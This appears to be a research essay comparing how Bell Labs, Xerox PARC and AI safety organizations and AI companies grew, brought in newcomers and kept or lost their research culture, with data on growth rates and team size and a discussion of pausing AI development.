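Nelson counts about 13 people who played a major part at some point, including metallurgists outside the group who made crystals of the necessary purity. Nobody assigned tasks or set a timetable, and the early project reports don't mention an amplifier. For about two years, the group faced no pressure to produce anything practical. Shockley did steer the group toward amplifiers, though Nelson couldn't tell how much of his influence came from authority and how much from enthusiasm.

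Bell Labs added people only after the discovery, much as DeepMind later did with AlphaGo. In 1948 it set up a separate development group under J. A. Morton, which had more staff than the research side by 1950. The research group began to grow quickly in 1951.

By then the original group was breaking up. Shockley had tried to get a patent based on his own field-effect idea, which would have left Bardeen and Brattain with little credit. Bell's lawyers found that another inventor had already patented the idea, but the attempt probably made it harder for the three to work together. Bardeen left in 1951 and Shockley a few years later. Bell Labs could continue the work without them because it now had departments working on semiconductors. OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up before it had trained as many people to take over its work.

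### What the telephone monopoly paid for

AT&T had a government-regulated near-monopoly on American telephone service. Customers paid their bills every month, so Bell Labs had a steadier income than a company that had to sell new products. AT&T could also count on using an invention decades later. Gertner notes that Bell Labs proposed a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began to test one in Chicago in the late 1970s.

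The size of the network made small improvements worth paying for. A cable that saved a little on each call would save AT&T that amount millions of times. Western Electric could manufacture the cable, and no rival could take the customers first.

Kelly twice offered to resign because he thought AT&T was underfunding important work, and each time he got the money. A monopoly doesn't have to spend its profits on basic research. John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, told Gertner he could only speculate about why Kelly's generation had invested so much in it when telephone companies elsewhere had not.

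In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by giving up its existing transistor patent rights and agreeing to stay out of the computer business. Start-ups in California could offer scientists a share of the company, while Bell Labs staff had to sign over their patents. Bell Labs was losing people for much the same reason that Google DeepMind lost some in 2026. Shockley had gone to California, where colleagues of his founded Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the two firms that invented the integrated circuit.

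### After the 1984 break-up

In 1984 the government broke up the Bell System. AT&T kept Bell Labs, but about 3,000 of its 22,000 employees left to form Bellcore, which did research for the new regional telephone companies. AT&T now had competitors, and research that might pay off in 20 years was harder to justify.

Arno Penzias, the Nobel laureate in charge of research, protected the old way of working for a few years. In 1990 he reorganized Bell Labs around the company's shorter-term needs, and another reorganization followed in 1995. Robert Dynes, a leading superconductivity researcher, left for the University of California. He said that good science had once been enough, but that relevance to the business had become the main test. Charles Shank, who left after Bell Labs closed the electronics laboratory he had led, thought that building a scientific culture took far longer than destroying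 one.

Headcount alone is a poor measure of this decline. Bell Labs later passed to Lucent, a company that AT&T spun off, and the reference entry *Bell Telephone Laboratories* gives its size under Lucent as about 16,000 people, slightly more than in the late 1960s. But researchers had less time to work on something before the company needed a return. Bell Labs now belongs to Nokia and has closed several sites, including its large building in Holmdel, New Jersey.

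### How far to trust the legend

*Invention & Technology* observes that people can cite Bell Labs to support almost any view of research. It had a forceful leader and unusual freedom, lone inventors and enormous teams, private profits and military contracts.

The freedom was also less complete than admirers suggest. In 1932 Karl Jansky traced radio static to interstellar space, which began radio astronomy, but managers barred him from pursuing it. *Business Week* wrote in 1954 that the freedom was partly "illusory", because Bell Labs chose people who would want to do what it needed. Nelson describes much the same thing more kindly, saying that managers seldom told researchers what to study but decided which kinds of scientist to hire.

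Bell Labs was lucky in its timing, since electronics was a young field with a lot left to discover. It also made expensive mistakes. Its Picturephone, a 1960s video telephone, was too costly and clumsy to succeed, and its managers saw little value in the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet.

Survivorship bias makes it harder to draw lessons from Bell Labs. People study it because it succeeded, and they rarely write about laboratories that also had long hallways and gave physicists freedom but produced nothing memorable. The same bias affects which groups within Bell Labs are remembered. In 1945, it authorized basic research groups on electron dynamics and physical electronics alongside the solid-state group. Few people have heard of those two groups, though they also worked under Kelly. A fair test of Bell's methods would include them, along with the industrial laboratories at General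 Electric, RCA and Du Pont that rivaled Bell Labs in the 1930s.

### What a small group could copy

A group of 20 could adopt several of Bell Labs' habits with few resources. It could hold a weekly study group, relieve its research leads of budgets and scheduling, and let people stop their own work to help a colleague. It could also start a new project mainly with people who already know the organization, and wait for a result before adding many more. The transistor group's history suggests a plausible reason for each habit, but doesn't prove that any of them was necessary.

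Freedom can also make up for lower pay. Nelson reports that Bell's salaries weren't especially high for an industrial laboratory, and that many scientists came because they could publish and choose their own problems. A nonprofit or government institute that can't match a frontier lab's salaries could offer the same freedom, if its funders allow it.

METR already has more people than there were scientists in the whole solid-state group that invented the transistor, and it has the money to hire more. But it can't copy the organization around that group. Shockley's team could get pure crystals from metallurgists down the hall, then hand its discovery to hundreds of development engineers and a factory. If the project had failed, Bell Labs would still have had several hundred other researchers and the same telephone revenue the next year.

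Nelson doubted that a small company's laboratory could pay for such work without knowing what it would get back. He thought universities with strong science departments were the main alternative. Xerox tried another alternative in 1970 when it founded PARC, a small laboratory with a rich parent company.

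## Xerox PARC: a small laboratory that limited its own size

Xerox, a copier company, opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970. By the mid-1970s most researchers there had a personal computer and could send documents over a local network to a laser printer, at least ten years before ordinary offices could buy anything similar. Most of this system came from PARC's Computer Science Laboratory, which had about 50 professional staff. Robert Taylor, who built the laboratory, hired selectively, kept almost everyone at the same level of the hierarchy, and tried to find other jobs for people their colleagues rated poorly.

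### Several laboratories in one center

In 1969, Xerox bought a computer manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems. Xerox's research chief, Jack Goldman, argued that a company in the computer business needed a research laboratory to match. Xerox's chairman had also announced that the company would develop "the architecture of information". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), almost everyone who joined PARC early had a different idea of what it was for.

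Goldman chose the physicist George Pake to run PARC. It began with three laboratories, for computer science, systems science and general science, and soon added one for optics.

| Date | Size | Group |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Perhaps fewer than 20 | All of PARC |
| The laboratory's first year | About 15 | Computer Science Laboratory, researchers |
| Later 1970s | About 50 | Computer Science Laboratory, professional staff |
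| 1985 | About 350 | All of PARC, including managers and support staff |

The figure of 50 is inferred from a remark in *Personal Distributed Computing* by Chuck Thacker, who designed much of the laboratory's hardware. He wrote that no more than five people ever worked mainly on hardware, roughly a tenth of the professional staff. If the laboratory took five years to grow from 15 people to 50, it grew by 27% a year, a little more slowly than METR has grown recently.

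It isn't clear how far Taylor chose this size. He spoke of headcount as something a manager eventually runs out of, and in his last years at PARC he wanted PARC to spend more on computer research. But he did choose how to fill the positions he had. He thought one superior researcher was worth 10 or 20 who were merely very good, so he had little interest in adding people just to get more work done.

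### Recruiting from a network he had funded

In the late 1960s Taylor had run the computing office at ARPA, the American military's research agency, which paid for much of the leading university work on computers. So he already knew most of the good people. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) W. Taylor* (2008), he recalled that a small company, Berkeley Computer Corporation, was failing just as PARC opened. Nine of PARC's first employees came from there, including Thacker and Butler Lampson, one of the main designers of PARC's computers. They had just built a computer together, so they brought a good deal of shared context to the new laboratory.

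To find later recruits, Taylor asked professors to name their most promising graduate students. He also asked the students themselves, who sometimes gave better answers.

Each candidate gave a talk of at least an hour to the whole laboratory, then spent the rest of two days in individual interviews with as many researchers as possible. Taylor then called all the researchers together to argue about whether to make an offer, usually for longer than most of them wanted. He listened for strong support as well as objections, because he believed that someone who had argued for a candidate would help that person succeed. New hires therefore started with at least one colleague who had a reason to help them.

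Hiring this way takes a lot of the researchers' time. Suppose 50 researchers attend a one-hour talk and a one-hour meeting, and 12 of them interview the candidate for an hour each. That takes 112 hours per candidate. If the laboratory hires one candidate in three, each hire takes 336 hours, or more than eight weeks of one person's time. With eight hires a year, the laboratory spends about 3% of its time on hiring. If it tried to double in a year, it would spend about 18%, and it would still have to train everyone it hired.

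### One level and a weekly argument

Unlike PARC's other laboratories, the Computer Science Laboratory had no permanent groups. Researchers moved between projects, and anyone who wanted to start a project had to persuade colleagues to join. Staff called this "Tom Sawyering", after the boy who gets his friends to paint a fence for him. Thacker considered it a continuous form of peer review, because dull projects attracted no help.

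Everyone in the lab met each week for a session called Dealer, where one member presented an idea and the others argued with it. The Computer History Museum's *The PARC Computer Science Laboratory (CSL)* describes their feedback as frank and sometimes brutal. Taylor tried to teach people to reject an argument without rejecting the person who made it, and admitted that he didn't always succeed.

A weekly meeting with one presenter suits a group of this size. In a laboratory of 50, each person presents about once a year. With 200 people, each would wait four years between presentations, and most of the audience would never get a chance to speak.

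Taylor's own attention was limited too. Bill Spencer, who later ran PARC, recalled that Taylor would spend eight to ten hours talking to every member of his laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Bob Taylor assembled the team that invented personal computing* (2017). That allows 10 to 12 minutes per person in a laboratory of 50, but three at most in a laboratory of 200.

Even with well under 50 people, some of Taylor's methods were too much for one manager. Each year, every researcher wrote a page or two about their work and colleagues commented on it. Taylor used the write-ups and comments to set pay rises. Once he had about 15 people, he found that reading everything took too long, so he handed part of the reading to the most senior researchers, which made the structure a little less flat than it looked.

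Every few years Taylor also asked each researcher to sort all the others into four groups, from best to worst. He kept the answers secret and later destroyed them. If several people had put the same colleague in the bottom group, he tried to find that person a job elsewhere. He told the Computer History Museum that this raised everyone's spirits and made room for better people, though he accepted that it might seem cruel. It may not have raised the spirits of the people he moved. The method also risks punishing someone whose work few colleagues understand, though this was less likely among people who met every week.

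### The Alto and Ethernet

In 1970 Taylor wanted to give researchers small computers built around a screen, instead of having them all share a large one. Lampson and Thacker thought it was too soon. The laboratory first needed a working computer, and the researchers wanted a PDP-10. Xerox objected because a rival of its new subsidiary made the PDP-10, so the researchers built their own copy. Building it gave them local suppliers, practice in making hardware and a memory board design they could reuse.

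In September 1972 Lampson and Thacker asked Alan Kay, who led a group in the Systems Science Laboratory, whether he had any money. Kay had about $250,000 set aside for other machines. He wanted a portable computer that children could use, Lampson wanted a very cheap PDP-10, and Thacker wanted a much faster version of an existing small computer. The Alto was a compromise among these three goals. Thacker and a colleague began work in November, and the first machines were running in April 1973. They kept the design simple because a complicated one would have been too much for so few people.

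PARC then needed a way to connect the Altos. Robert Metcalfe of the Computer Science Laboratory and David Boggs of Systems Science developed Ethernet, which connects computers through a single shared cable. A computer waits until the cable is quiet, then sends its message in a packet labeled with the recipient's address. If two packets collide, both senders stop, wait a random time and try again. The idea came partly from a Hawaiian radio network. According to the website History of Computer Communications, Taylor had let Metcalfe spend several months in Hawaii finishing his PhD, although PARC had hired him for something else.

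These shared tools partly replaced the managers and planning meetings used elsewhere. Lampson (1988) writes in *Personal Distributed Computing*, a companion to Thacker's paper, that the Alto's software had no grand plan. Programs in different languages couldn't call one another, and the whole system had only a file format and the network protocols in common. It was consistent mainly because its builders talked to one another every day.

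PARC's researchers also used what they built. Kay (2004), in *The Power Of The Context*, credits Lampson with two rules, that everything should be engineered for 100 users and that the researchers should rely on it for their own work. Kay and others resisted at first, expecting the extra engineering to slow them down. He later thought it had made many important projects usable at least a year earlier than they had hoped. A researcher who wrote papers with a colleague's text editor would soon find its faults and could report them to that colleague.

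Useful ideas spread quickly as a result. In early 1975 Dan Ingalls, from Kay's group, showed all of PARC a fast way to move blocks of an image around the screen. Colleagues asked for the code, and within two months people throughout the center were using it. Email helped people who joined a discussion late, because someone could send them all the earlier messages. But messages piled up even then, and Warren Teitelman, another researcher, came back after a week out of touch to find 600 of them.

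Building for themselves also gave the researchers blind spots. Lampson reports that their database research went badly because the laboratory had little use for databases. They never thought of the spreadsheet, probably because they rarely had to do budgets.

### The price of keeping apart

Taylor didn't want to be the laboratory's official head at first, because he would have had to spend time with Xerox's executives. He recruited Jerome Elkind for the post and took the title himself only after some of the researchers asked Pake not to bring Elkind back from a temporary assignment. Pake also let the researchers work without interference from the rest of Xerox. This was pleasant for them, but few people elsewhere in the company understood their work or had any stake in it.

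Until about 1976, Xerox had no organization for turning PARC's prototypes into products. In August 1976 it rejected a proposal to mass-produce the Alto. In 1977 researchers demonstrated their system to Xerox's managers and their wives in Florida. Taylor remembered the wives eagerly trying the machines while the men stood against the wall. He thought the men considered typing a job for secretaries.

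The small staff also had more work because it lacked an outside partner. A Xerox development group was supposed to build the Dorado, a computer about ten times as powerful as the Alto, but pulled out, so the Computer Science Laboratory had to build it. One of the designers recalled that nobody who would have to do the work wanted to. In 1984, PARC still didn't have enough Dorados for everyone.

Relations inside PARC were poor too. Taylor complained that computer research produced far more than the rest of the center but got less than a third of the money. Bob Spinrad, who then ran PARC under Pake, agreed and proposed gradually shifting resources to it. Pake refused and put Spencer, a fellow physicist, in charge of half the center. Spencer admired Taylor's way with people but concluded that Taylor's fight to protect his own laboratory had made all of PARC dysfunctional. Taylor's low opinion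 of the other laboratories was unfair to at least the optics laboratory, which had brought in the laser printer.

Few researchers left during the 1970s, so Taylor's rankings must have opened only a few places. The low turnover preserved shared context but left little room for new people, and Kay later compared PARC to an organism living in its own waste products.

### Taylor leaves, and a dozen colleagues follow

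By 1983 Spencer ran all of PARC. In Taylor's account, Spencer refused a pay rise for Boggs and ordered Taylor to meet him early every Monday, knowing that Taylor usually started work at 10 or 11. Spencer complained that Taylor had not trained a successor or helped Xerox use the laboratory's technology. Taylor rejected both complaints and announced his resignation at the weekly meeting in September. Somebody at the back told Spencer to quit when he asked the staff what they wanted him to do.

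Taylor started a new laboratory in Palo Alto for the computer company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). By January 1984 a dozen people from the Computer Science Laboratory had joined him, about a quarter of its staff if it still had 50. Thacker and Lampson were among those who followed him. The PARC laboratory had depended on Taylor, which gives some support to Spencer's complaint about a successor.

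PARC had been losing people for three years by then. Kay went on sabbatical in 1980 and never returned. Others left because companies such as Apple were bringing similar computers to market while Xerox wasn't.

### What Xerox gained

According to IEEE Spectrum, the laser printer alone repaid Xerox's investment in PARC's first decade, with interest, though people often say that Xerox got nothing from the center. Taylor, who had little good to say about Xerox, called the printer a billion-dollar-a-year business that had more than paid for PARC.

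Gary Starkweather had the idea for the laser printer at Xerox's older research center in New York State, where his boss thought he was wasting his time. He moved to PARC, and by 1973 its researchers had connected his printer to Altos over Ethernet. Xerox nearly missed this opportunity as well. It refused to bid for an order of five printers because repairs might have cost it $150,000. In 1974, when a committee seemed about to choose a different technology, Goldman commandeered a plane and took two senior executives to see the printer working.

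The laser printer had an advantage over PARC's other inventions because it was partly a copier, and Xerox knew how to make and sell copiers. The company eventually sold the Star, a computer based on the Alto. Taylor blamed the Star's failure on salespeople who barely understood it, while others thought it was too slow and expensive. Former PARC researchers took ideas from the center to Apple, Microsoft and Adobe, which made far better use of them.

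### Did the results come from being small?

The laboratory's small size made its methods possible, but it probably wasn't the main reason for its success. IEEE Spectrum estimated that in the mid-1970s nearly half of the world's top 100 computer scientists worked at PARC. Fifty less gifted people working the same way would have achieved much less. Kay also gives much of the credit to the ARPA community, where many of the researchers had spent years working toward similar goals. Xerox funded the work without asking for quick results, and memory chips were becoming cheap enough to build an Alto.

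PARC's small groups sometimes failed. While Thacker's small group was building the Alto, another small group with the same rich parent company tried to divide office work among 12 linked computers, with one for editing, another for filing and so on. PARC shut that project down because the Alto was already spreading through the building.

Taylor's laboratory at DEC is better evidence for his methods. He used the same interviews, rankings and flat structure there, and he recalled that it built what was then the world's fastest computer. But he began with many of the same people, so this can't show that the methods would work for anyone else. Taylor wasn't sure they applied outside computer research.

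A cap on size makes most sense when people need to know about all of their colleagues' work, and when someone else can develop or use what they produce. Taylor's laboratory at PARC met the first condition but not the second. Whether a safety team meets the second depends on its job. Google DeepMind's safety researchers can hand a working method to the engineers who train Gemini, but if Britain's AI Security Institute had stopped at 50 people, it would have had to test fewer models.

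A group that reaches its cap can also help start another group. In the 1980s Taylor persuaded DEC to open a laboratory near Paris under two researchers he had known since 1969, one of whom had worked at PARC for about five years. Staff moved between Taylor's laboratory and the new one for a few weeks to a few years, so the new laboratory could draw on the older one's experience without making it larger.

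## How the cases compare on growth rate, onboarding and culture

Xerox PARC's computer laboratory took perhaps five years to triple in size, while Redwood Research and Anthropic each took about one. Redwood then shrank to two people, and Anthropic now has 5,300. The table lists 14 organizations in order of their fastest known growth. The sizes are only roughly comparable, because some counts cover researchers and others all staff. Some of the growth rates are based on less than a year of hiring.

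| Organization | Size, first and latest | Fastest yearly growth | Money | How newcomers learned | Leadership | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | 1 researcher (2023), over 100 technical staff (2026) | From 1 to about 30 in the first year | Government | Unknown | Three directors in three years | Kept growing |
| Conjecture | 4 (2021), at least 22 (2023) | Up to 450% | Venture capital | Unknown | Unknown | Could not raise enough to keep growing |
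| Anthropic | 7 (2021), 5,300 (2026) | About 250% | Investors, customers | Talks, memos, asking Claude | Founders stayed | Kept growing; some former staff say the culture suffered |
| Redwood Research | 6 or 7 (2021), 12 (2025) | About 200% | Philanthropy | Bootcamps | New chief executive | Fell from about 20 to 2, then regrew |
| OpenAI | 375 (2023), several thousand (2026) | About 160% | Investors, customers | Unknown | Five safety leaders left in 2024 | Company grew but dissolved safety teams |
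| Google DeepMind safety team | 16–26 (2023), 30–50 (2024) | About 65% | Google | Discussing projects with colleagues | Same leaders | Lasted |
| MIRI research team | 11 (2017), 20 (2020), now unknown | About 35% | Philanthropy | Workshops before hiring | New chief executive in 2023 | Gave up its main research |
| METR | About 20 (2024), 35 (2026) | About 32% | Philanthropy | Some began as assistants or contractors | Founder stayed | Growing, short of research leads |
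| PARC computer laboratory | 15, then about 50 (1970s) | About 27% | Xerox | Weekly debates, shared projects | Taylor left in 1983 | Major inventions, then an exodus |
| Bell Labs | 11,000 (about 1960), 25,000 (early 1980s) | About 4% | Telephone monopoly | Courses, study groups | Kelly led for decades | Major discoveries, decline after 1984 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 4 (2005), about 40 at its peak, closed 2024 | Unknown | Philanthropy | Two-year scholars program | Founder stayed | University froze hiring, then closed it |
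| Apollo Research | 8 (2023), now unknown | Unknown | Grants at first | Unknown | Unknown | Growing, added products |
| Arcadia Impact's team | 1, then 8 (2026) | Unknown | Government grant | Culture plan from a training program | One organizer leaving | Too early to tell |
| US AI institute | Unknown | Unknown | Government | Unknown | First director left in 2025 | Survived, but small |

### Did faster growth go with worse outcomes?

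The organizations that grew faster did somewhat worse, but the evidence is thin. Ten of the organizations have a known growth rate, and five of those at least doubled in size in a year. Three of those five then went badly, if we count OpenAI because of what happened to its safety teams. Of the five that grew more slowly, only MIRI went badly.

Chance could easily produce that difference. Four of the ten organizations had bad outcomes, and 66 of the 252 ways to pick five organizations include at least three of those four. So even if growth had no effect on outcomes, the fast group would look this bad about one time in four. If PARC also counts as a failure, because a quarter of the laboratory followed Taylor out, the figure rises to one in two.

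The organizations aren't a random sample either, since each was included because it left a public record. Success can also cause fast growth, since customers and governments give more money to a group that is doing well. So these ten cases couldn't establish that growth causes failure, even if the organizations that grew faster had always done worse.

Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are exceptions to the pattern in one direction, and MIRI is an exception in the other. Fast growth was also common among AI companies at the time. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that the model developer Cohere grew from 150 to 275 people in the same year that OpenAI doubled and Anthropic more than tripled. Growth alone therefore can't explain why OpenAI lost its safety leaders and Anthropic kept its founders.

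The two companies do differ in how many people leave. Guo and colleagues report that in 2021–2023, 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 67% at OpenAI. That works out to attrition of about 11% a year at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. These figures come from an admiring profile and from a time when Anthropic had at most about 300 staff, so they are weak evidence about the company today.

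The timing of a group's hiring seems to explain the outcomes better than its speed. Redwood, Conjecture and MIRI hired people to pursue methods that hadn't yet worked. Bell Labs expanded its transistor effort, and DeepMind its AlphaGo team, after a few people had a result. The AI Security Institute had no such result, but it had a defined job, testing models, and more people could clearly help with that. However, this explanation comes from the same cases it explains, so it still needs testing on others.

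### Stalls from inside and outside

One way to tell whether a stall began inside or outside an organization is to ask what would have restarted growth. The Future of Humanity Institute's stall began outside, since permission from the faculty would have let it grow again. The stalls at Redwood, MIRI and OpenAI began inside. Redwood's leaders already thought it was too large in 2023, so neither money nor permission would have helped. MIRI's leaders had lost faith in the research, and OpenAI had plenty of money when it dissolved its safety teams.

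The dismissals at NIST and the 1984 break-up of the Bell System had causes outside the organizations, and slower hiring would not have prevented either. Conjecture is a mixed case. More money would have restarted its growth, but funders held back partly because they had doubts about its work. PARC is also a mixed case, since Taylor and Xerox's managers each blamed the other. METR's shortage of research leads is mostly due to the labor market, though METR also decides how good a candidate has to be.

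Growth can still make an organization more vulnerable to outside problems, as it did at the Future of Humanity Institute and NIST's AI institute.

### Small and large teams in science

A much larger body of evidence concerns the number of people who work on a single paper. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published in Nature in 2019, analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to know whether a work displaced earlier ideas or built on them, and they judged this by how later authors cited it:

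D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and C is the number that cite its references but not the work. D is 1 ("disruptive") if all these papers cite the work but none of its references, and −1 ("developmental") if they all cite both.

Papers by small teams scored as more disruptive than papers by large teams. The 2017 draft of *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* reports that solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write one of the 5% most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper. Part of the difference in disruption arises because small and large teams do different kinds of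 science, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when Wu and his colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for content.

The sociologist John Walsh told The Conversation that people in small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake. Redwood's history fits this, since it lost so many staff by changing direction.

In October 2026, the sociologists Huang and Xie disputed the finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They point out that larger teams cite more references. A longer list makes it more likely that a later paper will cite something on it, which raises B and C and pushes D down toward zero. To remove this effect, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new score that compares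 a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. By that score, larger teams were more disruptive in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. They add that Nobel Prize-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for comparable papers.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, arguing that the new score makes nearly everything look disruptive. A reference can pull the score below zero only if more than half of the papers citing the work also cite that reference. Most references are too obscure for that, and the new score gives them as much weight as the famous ones. Their example is a Nobel-winning 1995 experiment that extended another group's discovery from one element to another. It scores −0.55 on the original measure and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel papers that the original measure classes as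 developmental, the new one reclassifies 106.

The reply makes a good case against the new score but doesn't fully support the original claim. Lin and colleagues compared papers with the same number of references and found that large teams were still more likely to produce strongly developmental work, which is weaker than showing that small teams produce more breakthroughs. The two sides also disagree about whether D falls as reference lists get longer, perhaps because they used different sets of papers. Lin, Li and Wu warned in an earlier defense, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), that counting citations for only five years can reverse the result, but Huang and Xie found the original pattern even over two years.

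Even if the 2019 finding is right, it is weak evidence about how large a safety organization should be. These studies define a team as the list of authors on a paper, and a company of 5,300 people can put three of them on a project. The draft also reports consistent exceptions in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. Its data covered only journals, and much AI safety research appears at conferences.

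Evans told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, that in light of the finding, funders should behave like venture capitalists and back many small, "largely disconnected" efforts. That supports Marius Hobbhahn's case for more safety groups. But in the draft's data, small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. This may be because cautious reviewers pick safe proposals, or because teams feel bound to do what they promised. A small safety group that depends on grants could have the same problem.

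### Arnold on careful habits in large organizations

In 2023 Raymond Arnold, who works for the organization behind an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that AI companies were underestimating an organizational problem. The companies planned to raise capabilities one step at a time, using weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe. Arnold wrote that before each step, somebody has to ask whether the next system is safe to run, and the company has to be able to stop indefinitely if it isn't. In Arnold's view, everyone with power at the company has to see being ready to stop as a main part of the job, including senior engineers, who could take what they know to a rival.

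He expected this to be especially hard in larger organizations. Careful work is slow, so people who doubt the danger look for ways around it. Engineers who have sat through pointless safety procedures may stop taking any of them seriously. The signs that it is time to stop are subtle, and people don't want to notice something that would wreck a major plan. Unless managers can give a paused team other work, staff worry about layoffs and press to start again. Those who disagree with the pause can leave.

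Most people he spoke to at AI companies agreed that this mattered, but he thought they treated it as one of their top seven priorities when it had to be in the top three. He advised small companies to stay small until they had a good culture and a plan for keeping it as they grew.

Arnold compared AI companies with high-reliability organizations, which do complex, dangerous work and very rarely fail. The usual examples are nuclear power plants, airports and nuclear aircraft carriers. He also described a hospital group in Iowa that reported far fewer serious safety failures after eight years of effort, though he wasn't sure he believed its figures. Hospitals have the advantage of being able to see when they have harmed a patient. Eight years is also longer than Anthropic has existed, and a company that doubles in size every year would be 256 times as large by the end of that time.

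Arnold notes that 18-year-olds with six months of training run much of an aircraft carrier, so an organization can be reliable with many newcomers. If sailors stay for three years, a third of the crew is new each year, the same share as in a company that grows by 50% a year. But a carrier's crew repeats known procedures, which an instructor can teach and test. Much of what a newcomer to a safety team needs to know is why colleagues abandoned an idea, which drills don't cover.

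Training doesn't guarantee good habits either. One commenter's wife had worked in a high-security laboratory with dangerous viruses, where staff had to complete about a month's training and pass an exam before they could enter. They still put off changing the filters in their protective suits and worked through the night without sleep. The commenter thought people relaxed because nothing had gone wrong so far. If so, experienced staff may be more careless than new staff, and low turnover would make the problem worse.

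Other commenters disputed the comparison. One thought the designers of computer chips and self-driving cars were a better model, because they build new things rather than operate familiar ones. These designers often have a separate checking team, sometimes larger than the design team, that tries to find as many serious faults as possible before release. Having a separate team answers part of Arnold's worry, since not every engineer has to be equally cautious. OpenAI moved away from such separation in 2026, when it merged its safety and research organizations.

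Another commenter predicted that government regulation had forced almost every company with a strong culture of responsibility to develop one. Arnold doubted that any rules he could imagine would be enough, and he expected pointless ones to cause a backlash. Someone else thought Arnold's advice was too weak, arguing that only a company's top priority counts because staff with two priorities will use each as an excuse for neglecting the other. Arnold replied that a small group of leaders can pursue several goals even if it gives the staff only one.

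Large labs have since shown that they can stop for a while. OpenAI canceled a launch, and Anthropic delayed a training run. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, according to the report Slashdot quotes. Arnold's test is harder because it involves a pause with no foreseeable end while rivals keep working.

### What each way of keeping a culture costs

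| Method | Main cost | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing hiring | Work that nobody does | Anthropic's slowdown in 2024 ended within months |
| Selecting for values | Interview time, fewer candidates | Amodei still came to doubt some recruits' motives |
| Writing things down | Time to write and read | OpenAI's written safety rules leave out the options it rejected |
| Small teams | Less capacity, dependence on a few people | PARC's laboratory lost a quarter of its staff with Taylor |
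| Splitting off new groups | Duplicate administration, loss of experienced staff | MIRI's Agent Foundations researchers left without secure funding |

Hiring more slowly is the only method that directly reduces the share of newcomers, and it's the hardest to keep up when there is money to hire. METR has grown slowly mainly because it can't find enough suitable people, so its record is weak evidence about whether an organization can hold back when it could hire faster.

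Writing things down takes little effort per reader, but it only helps if people read the records. Guo and colleagues report that anyone at Anthropic can open a channel of personal notes about their projects and ideas. If all 5,300 employees wrote 200 words a day, one person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 70 hours to read each day's notes. Staff will have to search the notes or have an AI agent summarize them. Secrecy also limits this method, because newcomers may not be allowed to open some documents. Vendrov describes today's Anthropic as "a massive organization with many silos and secrets".

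Small teams inside a large company can become the same kind of silo. Google DeepMind's way of staffing safety projects and PARC's weekly meeting both help prevent this, but they get harder to run beyond about 50 people.

Splitting off a group works best when the new group takes money and administration with it or can borrow them. The AI governance team that left Oxford has outlived the institute it came from. But a split can also harm people outside both groups. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they created its strongest competitor in the race that Bengio and Coxon want to stop.

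Anthropic has added a legal safeguard that makes it harder for new shareholders to force the company to abandon its purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company the seven founders control, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can appoint a majority of the board. These arrangements protect the founders' intentions from investors, but they do little for an employee who thinks the founders are wrong.

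### When a shared culture silences dissent

A company that selects more carefully for shared beliefs has fewer people who might notice that one of those beliefs is mistaken. Anthropic is the clearest example, because staff there reportedly treat several of Amodei's opinions as obvious. People who agree on so much may examine their own company's plans less closely than a rival's.

Recruiting through friends and a single movement has a similar effect. Redwood hired almost entirely from effective altruism, and Nolan reports that many of Anthropic's early staff also came from that movement. In a small field, dissenters may also need a reference from the people they criticize. Redwood's critics avoided this risk by staying anonymous.

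Guo and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side, writing that Anthropic encourages staff to challenge its leaders openly. But Vendrov found that a company can welcome criticism without changing its plans because of it.

Arnold's proposal makes this problem more acute. He wants nearly everyone to accept that AI could be catastrophic, so that they will agree to stop. Staff who share that belief might stop more readily, or they might trust their own judgment so much that they see no need to. High-reliability organizations try to avoid such overconfidence through shared habits of doubt. Staff report near misses without fear of punishment for honest mistakes, and in a crisis the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. PARC's weekly debates served a similar purpose, though an unpopular researcher could lose their place through Taylor's secret rankings.

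A lab could find out which kind of culture it has by checking its records for how often junior staff tried to delay a launch or a training run in the past year, how often they succeeded, and how many of those who tried still work there.
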